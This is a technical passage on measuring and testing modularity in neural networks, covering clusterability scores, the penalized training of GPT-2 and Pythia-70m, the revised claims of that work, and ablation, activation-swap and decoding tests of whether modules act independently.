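The score falls from 0.40 to 0.03, although A affects B exactly as before. Virtual weights avoid this problem. Someone who prefers to score the stored matrices can first rescale every coordinate to the same typical size on test data.

Weights that don't affect the network's output can raise C. Suppose a matrix has 5 units of squared weight inside modules and 5 between them, so that C is 0.5. If the network adds 90 units inside the modules, all feeding neurons that never activate, C rises to 0.95 even though the crossing weights are as large as before. The remedy is to remove neurons that never activate on test data, or whose output is never used, and to report the total crossing weight alongside C.

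Spreading a signal over many weights also raises C, because C squares them. Suppose a neuron in A sends a signal to B through one weight of 1, and the squared weights inside modules add up to 9. C is then 9/10. If 100 neurons in A instead carry copies of the signal, each with a weight of 0.01 to B, B receives the same total, but the squared crossing weight drops from 1 to 0.01. C rises to 0.999, even before counting the extra weights inside A. The n-cut is less vulnerable because it uses absolute values, which still add up to 1. A large difference between C computed with squares and with absolute values is therefore a reason to look for a signal spread over many weights.

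### Penalizing the eigenvalues

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* also turns its score into a penalty. The k-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian is close to zero when the graph nearly separates into k groups. These eigenvalues have gradients with respect to the weights, so training can lower them. The researchers penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small plain networks that classified shrunken images of digits.

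| | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Networks scoring below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but randomly shuffling the weights lowered it further. The improvement therefore came from the mix of weight sizes, not their arrangement. After pruning, however, most of the penalized networks had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies.

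Starting with clustered weights worked better in somewhat larger plain networks. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the initial weights between different tags by 0.6 and those within a tag by 4.6, then trained the networks as usual. After pruning, the n-cut on full-size digits was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled copies, with no loss of accuracy. The same approach had little effect on convolutional networks.

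Constant skip edges don't change the gradient of a penalty that sums over edges, but they do change the gradient of an eigenvalue penalty, because each eigenvalue depends on the whole graph. In the worked example, the second eigenvalue is 0 without the skip edges, so it can't be lowered. With skip edges of weight 1, it is about 0.12, and lowering it would shrink A's write into B's coordinate. This makes eigenvalue penalties a plausible choice for small residual networks, although the published test used only networks without skip connections.

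### Reporting a score

A published score should come with enough detail for someone else to recompute it:

1. **Edges.** List the matrices in the graph and say how it represents skip connections. In a transformer, merge the copies of each stream coordinate or use virtual weights, and include the product of each attention head's value and write matrices. Name the routes that the score leaves out, such as attention patterns and normalization. State whether it uses absolute or squared weights, and whether the n-cut includes the factor of ½.

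2. **Basis and scale.** Say whether the modules own the stream's coordinates as trained or after a rotation, and how neurons and coordinates were scaled. If the researcher searched for the rotation with the best score, the control networks need the same search.

3. **Modules.** Say whether the modules were fixed before training or found by clustering, and give their number and volumes. For C, give the chance level for modules of those sizes.

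4. **Shuffled control.** Shuffle the entries within each stored matrix, leave the skip connections in place, and only then compute any virtual weights. Cluster each shuffled copy again if clustering chose the modules, and otherwise keep the same modules. Report the average and spread of the copies' scores as well as the trained network's own score.

5. **Unpenalized control.** Score networks trained with λ set to zero in the same way, to show whether the penalty produced the arrangement.

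## What happened when language models were trained for high clusterability

Golechha and colleagues ran the main test of a clusterability penalty on language models. In Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, the penalty raised clusterability (C) for four modules from 0.24 to 0.97 in two passes through the training text. But the modules in their language models were no more specialized by task than those in ordinary models. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they had reported that the modules were more specialized.

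### How they trained the models

The loss adds up C over all the penalized matrices:

total loss = cross-entropy − λ × (sum of C)

Cross-entropy is the task loss. The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign in one place and a plus sign in another, but only the minus sign rewards a high C. It gives λ as 40 in the text and 20 in its list of settings, and reports that results were stable across values. Both values are large. With λ = 40, raising one matrix's C by 0.01 offsets a 0.4 increase in cross-entropy, which is the increase caused by giving every correct token a third less probability.

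The modules, usually four, are equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. In GPT-2 Small, module 1 would consist of the first 192 residual stream coordinates and the first 768 neurons of each MLP. Golechha and colleagues also tried starting from groups found by spectral clustering, but the small advantage this gave disappeared during training. If the blocks are the same in every layer, the skip connections alone carry nothing between modules. But GPT-2 was already trained, so its features probably ran across all four blocks, and fine-tuning had to rearrange them.

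| Network | Task | Penalized | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 photographs | The 64 × 64 matrix between two fully connected layers | All other layers |
| One-layer transformer without LayerNorm | Addition modulo 113 | Every component | Nothing, according to the paper |
| GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70m | Wikipedia text | MLP read and write matrices | Attention, normalization, embedding and output |

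The penalty covers only the MLP matrices, which hold less than half of GPT-2 Small's parameters (about 57 million of 124 million). It may have covered even less, because Golechha and colleagues' training curve for all layers together includes only the read matrices, and they seem to have tested the model from that run. If so, its modules could also write directly into each other's coordinates.

They also penalized one GPT-2 matrix at a time and recorded the highest C it could reach before performance fell. Read matrices reached higher values than write matrices in every layer except the first. This suggests that restricting where a module's neurons write hurts performance more than restricting what they read.

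### What a score of 0.966 leaves

The exact score for Pythia-70m with four modules was 0.9658, so 3.42% of the squared weight still crossed between modules. A quarter of the weights lie inside modules and three quarters lie between them. Taking the matrix's average squared weight as 1:

inside modules: 0.9658 / 0.25 = 3.86

between modules: 0.0342 / 0.75 = 0.046

relative size: √(0.046 / 3.86) ≈ 0.11

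A typical cross-module weight is therefore 11% as large as a typical weight inside a module. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the other numbers of modules.

| Modules | C by chance | C before | C after two epochs | Relative size of cross-module weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 10% |
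| 8 | 0.13 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 9% |

Clusterability (C) falls as the number of modules grows, but the typical cross-module weight also gets smaller, because the remainder (1 − C) is spread over more of these weights.

With four modules, each neuron takes input from three times as many coordinates in other modules as in its own. If all the coordinates vary independently and by similar amounts, the other modules' combined contribution to a neuron is about 19% as large as its own module's. If they all shift the neuron's input in the same direction, the figure can reach about 33%, which is enough to change what many neurons do.

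The score also doesn't show how the remaining cross-module weight is distributed. An MLP read matrix in Pythia-70m has about 786,000 cross-module weights. A score of 0.966 could mean that all of them are small, or that 9,300 are as large as the weights inside modules and the rest are zero. Many small weights are more likely, because the penalty pushes each cross-module weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the push weakens as the weight shrinks.

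### How the claims changed

The penalty first appeared in a workshop paper on small image classifiers, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024). The paper measured the share of weight inside modules without squaring the weights, and its printed formula doesn't take absolute values either. If a neuron had incoming weights of 5 and −5 from two neurons in another module, the weights would cancel in the penalty, although the neuron would still receive the difference between the two activations. The 2025 paper prevents this cancellation by squaring the weights.

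The change also makes the scores hard to compare. The classifiers in the 2024 paper reached 0.99. If the researchers used absolute values in practice, the average cross-module weight was 0.3% as large as the average weight inside a module. With squared weights, a score of 0.99 would allow cross-module weights about 6% as large as those inside a module.

The first version of the 2025 paper, titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the claims to language models. It reported that modules specialized in different ways, and that a fine-tuned GPT-2 often needed only one module to answer correctly. The third version, from July 2025, has the more neutral title *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. It keeps the claim about smaller circuits but drops the one about specialization. A day later, Golechha, Cope and Schoots withdrew the 2024 paper, saying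 that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well.

### Specialization in the image classifier

The original evidence for specialization came from switching modules on and off in the CIFAR-10 classifier. Golechha and colleagues called a module sufficient for a class if the network still recognized that class with the other three modules set to zero. They called it necessary if accuracy on the class collapsed when they set only that module to zero. Module 1 was both sufficient and necessary for trucks, as was module 3 for deer. Module 0 was nearly sufficient for ships and also helped with airplanes and birds.

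These tests can make a module look specialized when it isn't, because accuracy on a class counts only photographs of that class. Suppose the network labels every photograph "truck" when only module 1 is on. Its accuracy on trucks is then 100%, so module 1 looks sufficient. If the network never uses the label "truck" when module 1 is off, module 1 looks necessary too. But module 1 may only raise the score for "truck", whatever the photograph shows. Counting how often the network labels other things "truck" would reveal this.

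Golechha, Cope and Schoots also didn't run the same tests on a classifier trained without the penalty. Four modules and ten classes give 40 pairs to examine, and a few may look specialized in any network.

### Two ways of counting modules in GPT-2

The first version's claim about GPT-2 rests on a chart whose caption and appendix describe different measurements. According to the caption, the chart shows how many modules each text sample needs for a correct prediction. Most samples needed one or two in the modular model, while a large fraction needed three or four in the ordinary one. But according to the appendix, the researchers took samples that the intact model got right, left one module on at a time, and counted how many of the four modules failed alone.

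| Which modules work | Modules needed | Modules that fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each work alone | 1 | 1 |
| Only A works alone | 1 | 3 |
| None works alone, but A and B work together | 2 | 4 |

Many samples in the modular model had a count of one, which supports opposite conclusions depending on what was counted. If the count is the number of modules needed, one module could handle each of these samples, which might be a sign of specialization. If it is the number of modules that fail alone, any of the other three could handle the sample, so the modules were largely interchangeable.

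Another interpretation is that the penalized layer had stopped mattering. When a researcher zeroes MLP neurons, the skip connection still carries the residual stream past them. If the model can predict the next token without the layer's MLP, every module will appear sufficient, even an empty one. Switching off all four modules at once would test this. If doing so harmed the modular model less than the ordinary one, that would suggest the penalty had moved computation out of the MLP and into parts of the model it doesn't cover.

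The revised paper reports a much worse result. GPT-2 failed on about 80% of samples when only one module was left on in layer 5. The paper's appendix still states that about 1% of samples in the modular model relied on all four modules, compared with 30% in the ordinary model. These figures can't describe the same test, because if each module alone fails on 80% of samples, an average of 3.2 modules fail per sample, so all four must fail on at least 20% of samples.

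Modules can be specialized even if they have a high failure rate. If one module handled grammar and another handled facts, most predictions would need both, and each module would fail alone. A better test of specialization is whether different modules fail on different kinds of text. Golechha and colleagues came closer to testing this with Gemma-1B, which they trained on chemistry questions and tested on groups of questions with similar meanings, but the results were weak. Separate modules may also be hard to find in chemistry, since questions about reaction rates and naming compounds draw on much of the same language and knowledge.

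### Smaller circuits

After the revision, Golechha and colleagues still claimed that modular networks have smaller circuits. For each class in CIFAR-10, they repeatedly removed weights that the network didn't need for recognizing that class, then counted those that remained. The ordinary classifier's circuits were on average 61% larger than the modular one's, with a range of 33% to 90% depending on the class. In the 2024 paper, the differences on handwritten digits ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%.

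The 2024 paper gives the same CIFAR-10 average, 61.25%, so the two papers seem to report the same experiment. The average is also less precise than it looks, because the ten percentages behind it correspond to simple fractions such as 5/8 and 6/7, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from sizes rounded to one or two digits.

Part of the reduction in circuit size probably follows directly from the penalty. When C is close to 1, about 3,072 of the 4,096 weights in the penalized layer are near zero, and pruning can remove them with almost no effect on performance. The network has about 267,000 weights, and a circuit contains at most about 1% of them, or roughly 2,700. Losing 3,072 usable weights in one layer could therefore account for much of the difference. Showing that modularity itself makes circuits smaller would require a comparison with an ordinary network that has equally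 many near-zero weights in that layer, scattered at random. This control is more important given Nainani's results with BIMT, where most of the improvement came from sparsity alone.

### Why the modules did not specialize

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned a control GPT-2 model on the same text without the penalty. Comparing the two models shows that the penalty didn't produce specialization, but not why, because there are several possible explanations. The model's modules could exchange information through attention, its cross-module weights were probably not zero, its module boundaries were arbitrary, and nobody had divided its training text into tasks.

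The penalty still let modules communicate through attention and the residual stream, which could explain why modules fail on their own. This communication explains the lack of specialization less well, because modules can exchange a lot of information and still do different jobs. Nobody measured how much information modules exchanged through these routes in the fine-tuned GPT-2, or whether they exchanged more than in the control.

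The same failure occurs without skip connections. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* applied the clusterability penalty to the fully connected layers of a plain convolutional network that classified photographs into 100 classes. The module that responded most strongly to a photograph was much less informative about its class than in networks trained by the paper's own method. An unpenalized skip connection may still have contributed to the failure in GPT-2.

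The calculation for Pythia-70m shows that the remaining cross-module weights could matter. A researcher could test this without further training by setting them to zero and measuring the loss. If the loss barely changes, the model wasn't relying on them. Golechha and colleagues put the number of cross-module weights at 1,024, which appears to be a mistake. A 64 × 64 layer with four equal modules has 1,024 weights inside modules (4 × 16 × 16) and 3,072 between them.

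Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have looked for specialization at the wrong granularity. A quarter of GPT-2 Small is large enough to contribute to many kinds of tasks. The specialized parts could be much smaller, or could be directions in activation space that don't line up with individual neurons.

Other networks provide good evidence for the second possibility. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for two parts where removing either one harmed only its own task. They scored this separation on a scale where 0 means none. In networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), groups of neurons scored 0.00, and searching for the best grouping raised this only to 0.08. The score was 0.37 after a learned rotation of the activations and 0.47 after a more flexible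 linear transformation.

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models. That evidence is weaker, because they tested whether sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning lay close together in each subspace, not whether removing a subspace harmed one ability. None of their networks was trained with a clusterability penalty, but their method could show whether the fine-tuned GPT-2 contains specialized subspaces that do not line up with its four blocks.

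Predicting Wikipedia text may not divide into four separable subtasks. Qian and colleagues limit their claim about modular solutions to modular problems. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found only weak modular organization in GPT-2, and only in the one domain whose problems the model could solve. A small model may lack the abilities that would form separate modules.

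Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks with a sparsity penalty on tasks that were separate by design. The networks received two binary numbers, a and b, and computed a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each in its own block of outputs. The researchers measured how much each weight affected each calculation and kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation. The remaining network still performed that calculation but did worse on the others. This also worked in a tiny transformer with residual connections and layer normalization.

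Part of this effect comes from the set-up, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems that a residual stream doesn't prevent specialization when the tasks are separate. Weights leading to the outputs for ab have no effect on a + b, so keeping only the weights for a + b cuts off the answer to ab, even if the two calculations share everything before the output. The hidden layers of Shi and colleagues' plain networks provide better evidence. They scored how far each important weight's influence was concentrated on a single calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. They don't give this measurement for the transformer.

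The clusterability penalty discourages connections between modules but doesn't reward specialization. A network can therefore reach C = 1 by running four smaller networks side by side, each of which does part of every task and contributes to the output. This seems the simplest explanation for the lack of specialization, since it applies to the plain classifiers as well as the language models.

Methods that reward specialization have had more success. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, each input activates only the module that responds most strongly, and the loss rewards clear choices while keeping all the modules in use. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. *CORTEX* (2026)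 assigns groups of weights in a language model to modules according to the gradients from each domain of text. It produced domain-specific modules and lowered the model's loss. Neither method requires small weights between modules.

The transformer for modular addition would be a good place to start separating these explanations. It solved its task with every component fully clustered, and it had no normalization through which modules could interact. If its four attention heads matched its four modules, the modules could not interact through attention either. The task also has natural parts, because networks usually solve it by representing each number as waves of a few frequencies. Golechha and colleagues found that the modular network's embedding used such waves in much the same way as an ordinary network's. Removing one module at a time would show whether each module handles its own frequencies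 or all four handle every frequency.

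## Testing whether the modules work independently

A network can have a high clusterability score and still have modules that depend on each other. Tests on the running network can detect this. But a failed test doesn't prove that a skip connection is responsible, because modules also often fail these tests in networks without skip connections.

### Modules in networks without skip connections

Béna and Goodman used two-module networks to measure how separate modules must be before they specialize. Each module sees one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if the two have the same parity and the other if they don't, so each module needs only the parity of the other's digit. The modules are recurrent, meaning that the same neurons update repeatedly, here for two to five time steps.

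Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They tested probing by freezing the network and training a separate classifier to recognize each digit from one module's activity. They tested ablation by training a classifier on both modules together, then switching one module off and measuring how much accuracy fell for each digit. They tested correlation by keeping one digit the same, varying the other, and checking how similar a module's activity stayed. A module is specialized if its results differ strongly between the two digits, and a network scores 1 if each module is fully specialized on a different digit.

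All three measures stayed low until very few connections joined the modules. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports thresholds from an earlier version of the experiment. Each module had 100 neurons, so 10,000 connections were possible in each direction. Two of the paper's three measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of these connections existed, and the third rose substantially only below about 11%. With 18% of the possible connections, the structural modularity score Q was 0.35 out of a possible 0.5, yet the modules showed little or no specialization.

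If all connections were equally strong, C would equal Q + 0.5. Under that assumption, specialization began at a C of about 0.99 by two measures and 0.90 by the third. The two-module version of Golechha and colleagues' Pythia-70m reached 0.983. The comparison is rough because real weights vary in size and the networks differ greatly, but it suggests that even a C of 0.98 doesn't guarantee specialization.

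Conditions in a transformer are less favourable to specialization than in the toy network. When Béna and Goodman fed both digits to both modules, specialization fell substantially and then depended mainly on whether each module was too small to recognize both digits by itself. A transformer's embedding can likewise write every token into both modules' coordinates. Specialization also disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, since knowing one then reveals much about the other. The topics and grammar of ordinary text are correlated too.

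Modules can also divide the work between them and still score low on specialization. When each module had its own output, one module often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized.

Wiring costs have had more success in plain networks. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning to train networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and no skip connections to move through grid worlds. Training included a wiring cost with neuron swaps, as in BIMT. They then grouped the neurons once by their weights and once by how strongly their activations correlated, and compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only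 by chance.

In general, stronger penalties made the two groupings agree more. But when the penalty did not apply to connections running straight up, the modules were highly isolated, yet the agreement index never exceeded 0.3. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the method for finding modules merges groups to maximize the sum of isolation and agreement. The exception is interesting because a skip connection is also an unpenalized straight-up link, but the networks are too different to show that skip connections would have the same effect.

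Soligo and colleagues also disabled modules by setting all their weights to −50. In one strongly penalized network, this cut up and down moves by 95%, and in another it cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a weakly penalized network, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. In the worlds with moving obstacles, the remaining moves didn't fail more often than before, so the other modules kept working.

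In those obstacle worlds, the strongest penalties removed every connection between modules. A plain network without those connections is a set of separate networks, so its modules must be independent. Partial separation guarantees much less. If a transformer with a C of 0.97 fails the tests below, its remaining cross-module weights are as plausible a cause as its skip connections.

### Removing one module, or all but one

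The simplest test is to remove module A and check whether module B changes. The researcher runs the network on test inputs and records B's activations, first normally and then with A's activations replaced by their average or by activations from an unrelated input. Setting A's activations to zero is easier, but it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Module B passes the test if its activations stay the same. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a drop in accuracy doesn't show that B changed. For example, accuracy fell in Liu and colleagues' modular addition network, but the remaining modules may not have changed.

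Removing one module at a time can miss a dependence that has a backup. Suppose modules C and D send module B the same signal, and B works normally if it receives either copy. Removing only C or only D doesn't affect B. Removing every module except B reveals the dependence but doesn't show which modules B needs, so it helps to run both tests.

Residual networks also carry forward what a module wrote in earlier layers. In the two-coordinate network from the list of routes, A's neuron in layer 1 writes a 3 into B's coordinate, and B's neuron in layer 2 reads it. If a researcher removes only A's neuron in layer 2, B's neuron still fires at 3, and B looks independent of A. Similarly, removing A's neurons from the tenth layer of a transformer leaves everything A wrote in the first nine layers in the residual stream. The tests on GPT-2 that left on one module in layer 5 have this limitation.

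Removing A completely means replacing the activations of its neurons and attention heads in every layer, and its residual stream coordinates from the embedding onwards. This can change B through normalization alone. If A owns half the stream and all coordinates are about the same size, zeroing A's half divides the root mean square by √2, and B's normalized inputs grow by 41%. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with each normalization scale held at its original value. If B no longer changes, removing A affected B only through the scale.

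### How later layers compensate

When part of a language model is missing, later layers often make up for some of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could be expected to produce backups.

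They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely next token. This could produce some of the apparent repair. If an ablation lowers that token's score, a late MLP may lower it less than usual, so the final score falls by less than the ablation removed.

Rushing and Nanda found partial compensation for single attention heads across several model families and sizes. In Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens, it occurred even for heads in the last layer. No attention or MLP layer comes after those heads, so the compensation must have come from the final normalization.

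Neighbouring layers can also counteract each other when no layers have been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. This is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average between neighbouring layers was about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. Layers further apart mostly did not oppose each other. The pattern is learned, since it was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%.

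Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next one's response by changing the size of the first layer's contribution before the next layer read it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly restoring it. This restoration was strongest in the early layers.

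If B's neurons compensate when A is removed, the output may hardly change while B changes a lot. A researcher who looks only at accuracy would then conclude that B is independent of A, even though accuracy held up because B responded to A's absence. If A's later neurons compensate instead, removing A from a single layer understates how much B depends on A.

Corrections by later layers can also quickly erase the evidence that one module affects another. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer responds to small changes along the main directions of a layer's contribution. For layers that correct each other, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change, and 0.5, which increases it by half. A change in A could reach B's neurons in layer 6 and be gone from the residual stream after layer 7. A test of independence therefore needs to check B's activations in every layer,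 not only the last.

GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern of correction. Researchers often try out methods on GPT-2, but a test that works there may underestimate how much modules depend on each other in newer models.

### Double dissociation

Double dissociation tests whether two modules, A and B, do different jobs. The researcher chooses a task for each module, removes module A, and measures accuracy on both tasks, then does the same with module B. The modules pass if removing each one harms only its own task. Both removals are needed because one task may be more easily disrupted than the other. If any damage to the network harms arithmetic before it harms spelling, removing a random group of neurons can look like removing an arithmetic module.

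Saha and colleagues turn the result into a score:

score = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

Negative results count as zero. Suppose removing module A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing module B lowers it by 10 on task A and 30 on task B. The score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

A high score shows that neither task depends much on the other task's module, but the modules may still interact, because module A can change module B's activations without affecting accuracy on task B. Independent modules can also score zero if both contribute to every task.

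Skip connections make it easy for a network to score highly when only a small part of it is modular. Suppose the early layers compute the answers to both tasks together and leave them in the residual stream. In the last layer, A's neurons pass on one answer and B's neurons pass on the other. Removing each of these two groups of neurons in turn gives a perfect double dissociation, even though the tasks share the computation that produces the answers. A researcher can detect this by removing each module's neurons from the last layer, then from the last two, and so on back to the first. The score would fall sharply once the ablation reached the shared layers.

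Neuroscientists have used double dissociations for decades, mostly in patients with brain injuries. Béna and Goodman point out that studies based on damage to one area at a time can give a biased picture of what depends on what, even when they find a double dissociation. Researchers can avoid part of this problem in a neural network by removing modules in any combination.

### Swapping A's activations between inputs

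A more direct test of independence changes what A is doing without removing it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and stores all the activations. They then run the first input again, but with A's activations copied from the second run, and measure

effect on B = size of the change in B's activations / size of B's normal difference between the two inputs

The score is 0 if B ignores the swap and 1 if B changes as much as it would with the other input. Averaging over many pairs of inputs gives a stable estimate. If B is fully independent of A, the score is 0 except for rounding errors. To test for partial independence, the researcher has to choose a maximum score in advance.

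Swapping A's activations has two advantages over removing them. The swapped-in activations come from a real input, so their size is usually normal and the normalization scale is less likely to change by an unrealistic amount. The score also distinguishes communication between A and B from shared input. A and B may be active together because both read the same words, but the swap changes only A and leaves B's own input unchanged.

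The position of the swap matters in a residual network. In the two-coordinate example, take the inputs (3, 0) and (1, 0). Layer 1 copies A's number into B's coordinate, giving the streams (3, 3) and (1, 1):

swap A's coordinate before layer 1: stream after layer 1 is (1, 1), effect on B = 1

swap A's coordinate after layer 1: stream after layer 1 is (1, 3), effect on B = 0

B depends entirely on A in both cases, but the second swap happens too late to show it. In a transformer, the swap should start at the embedding and replace A's activations in every layer and at every token. If the swap covers only one token, attention heads can still copy A's original information from other tokens.

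A researcher can also find out how the effect reaches B by holding some routes fixed. If the attention patterns keep their values from the first run, A can no longer influence B by changing which tokens B's heads attend to. Any reduction in the score is a measure of how much that route contributed. The researcher can do the same with the normalization scales, or with what A's neurons write into B's coordinates. The reductions won't necessarily add up to the total, because two routes can carry the same signal or cancel each other.

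### Decoding A's information from B

The last test checks whether B contains information that should be only in A. The researcher freezes the network and trains a separate decoder on B's activations alone to recover something A is responsible for. B passes if the decoder does no better than guessing on new inputs.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used such decoders to test their method, which blocks some training updates so that chosen examples can change only chosen parts of a network. They trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it. Images of 0–4 could update only the first half of the code, and images of 5–9 only the second half. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone.

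| How the network learned its code | Decoder's error on 0–4 | Decoder's error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing with regularization | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Regularization only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, and trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With gradient routing, the decoder produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half of the code contained little information about those digits. The split required an L1 penalty on the code, which was the main form of regularization.

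The last row shows why a failed decoder test is hard to interpret. That network never saw the digits 0–4 during training, yet the decoder reconstructed them as well as the others. A code that represents some pen strokes well also represents similar ones well, even without training on them. Béna and Goodman had a related problem. When they retrained a module's whole output stage, it recognized digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random. They had to pass the module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons before the test could detect any effect of training.

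A decoder may also find information that has no effect on what the network does. Saha and colleagues trained networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and found one direction of activity that predicted the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77, where 1 is perfect). Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Shared input makes false alarms especially likely in a transformer. If the embedding writes each word into both halves of the stream, a decoder can recover A's information from B even if no information passes from A to B. Combining the decoder with the swap solves this. The researcher replaces A's activations with those from an unrelated text and trains the decoder to recover a property of that text from B. B's own input contains no information about the unrelated text, so the decoder can succeed only if information passes from A to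 B.

Normalization can cause the opposite mistake. In the earlier normalization example, B's coordinate stays at 1 while A's is either 1 or 7, so a decoder can't recover A's value from B's coordinate in the raw stream. But after normalization, B's neurons receive either 1 or 0.2, which determines A's value. The decoder should therefore receive the same normalized numbers as B's neurons.

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing on a 34-layer ResNet that classified photographs. They first split the channels after the last convolutional layer, at a point that no skip connection crosses. This separated the two sets of classes well but reduced accuracy considerably. Splitting the channels in a middle layer worked only when they put an extra convolutional layer at the start of each decoder, "to break the residual connection". Without that layer, a skip connection would have carried each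 of the split channels unchanged into the layers that followed.

### The choice of basis

All these tests depend on how the researcher divides the network into modules. Modules usually consist of whole neurons, but two computations can share neurons and still be separable. If one task uses the sum of two neurons' activations and the other uses their difference, removing either neuron harms both tasks, but removing only the sum harms only the first task.

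Saha and colleagues tested for this in their eleven-task recurrent networks, which had 256 neurons each. They picked two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They first formed modules from the neurons whose activity varied most in each task. Next they looked for a rotation of the activity that would make two groups of coordinates serve as modules. Finally they allowed any invertible linear transformation, which can also stretch and skew the activity. The table gives the double dissociation scores for two activation functions.

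| Modules made of | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated coordinates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Coordinates after a linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks look completely entangled when modules are defined as groups of neurons, but a rotation reveals two fairly separate parts. In the tanh networks that judged motion or colour, however, rotations also scored close to zero, and only a more general linear transformation separated the tasks, with a score of about 0.28.

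A flexible search might find separate modules in any network, so Saha and colleagues checked for this. When the two tasks shared a computation, the best score under any linear transformation was 0.05. In the motion and colour networks, their trained transformations averaged 0.26. Random transformations that stretched the activity just as much averaged 0.001, and transformations trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01. The separation therefore seems to come from the networks rather than the search.

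The experiment is relevant to residual networks because these recurrent networks carry 80% of their state forward at each time step, much as a skip connection carries the residual stream past a layer. Saha and colleagues removed a subspace at every time step so that the network couldn't rebuild it. They have not done this in a transformer.

A penalized network whose modules fail an independence test at the level of neurons may still have independent parts in a rotated basis. But finding them there is weak evidence that the penalty worked if an unpenalized network has them too. The penalty was also supposed to put each computation into known neurons. A fair comparison therefore requires searching equally hard for the best rotation in both networks and also reporting the scores for the original modules.

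In a transformer, the search should use the same rotation in every layer, because otherwise the skip connection would carry parts of one module into another. Inside an MLP, however, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers can still remove a rotated subspace of the neurons' activity, but the rotated coordinates are not the units that the network computes with.

### Testing whether the penalty causes rerouting

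To find out whether the penalty made the network send more information over unpenalized routes, a researcher has to measure how much information each route carries during training, with and without the penalty, because passing or failing these tests doesn't show what the penalty did.

The fairest comparison starts from a single partly trained network. One copy continues training with the penalty and the other with λ set to zero, on the same data in the same order. Both copies start with the same features and the same traffic between modules, which matters because the modules of an unpenalized network are arbitrary groups of neurons. If the control were trained separately from the start, it might have heavy traffic on every route just because its features are spread across all the groups.

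Any penalty that removes most of the MLPs' weights may shift work to attention, so a third copy of the network is useful as a control. It trains with the same kind of penalty on the same matrices, but the weights that count as crossing between modules are chosen at random. If use of the unpenalized routes grows as much in the control as in the network trained with the original penalty, the cause is the loss of weights and not the pressure towards modules.

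At regular intervals, the researcher saves all three networks and uses the swapping test to measure how much information passes from A to B. To isolate one route, they replace A's activations along that route with those from another input and hold all other routes at their original values. The change in B shows what that route can carry on its own. Testing each route this way avoids much of the confusion caused when later layers compensate for a blocked route.

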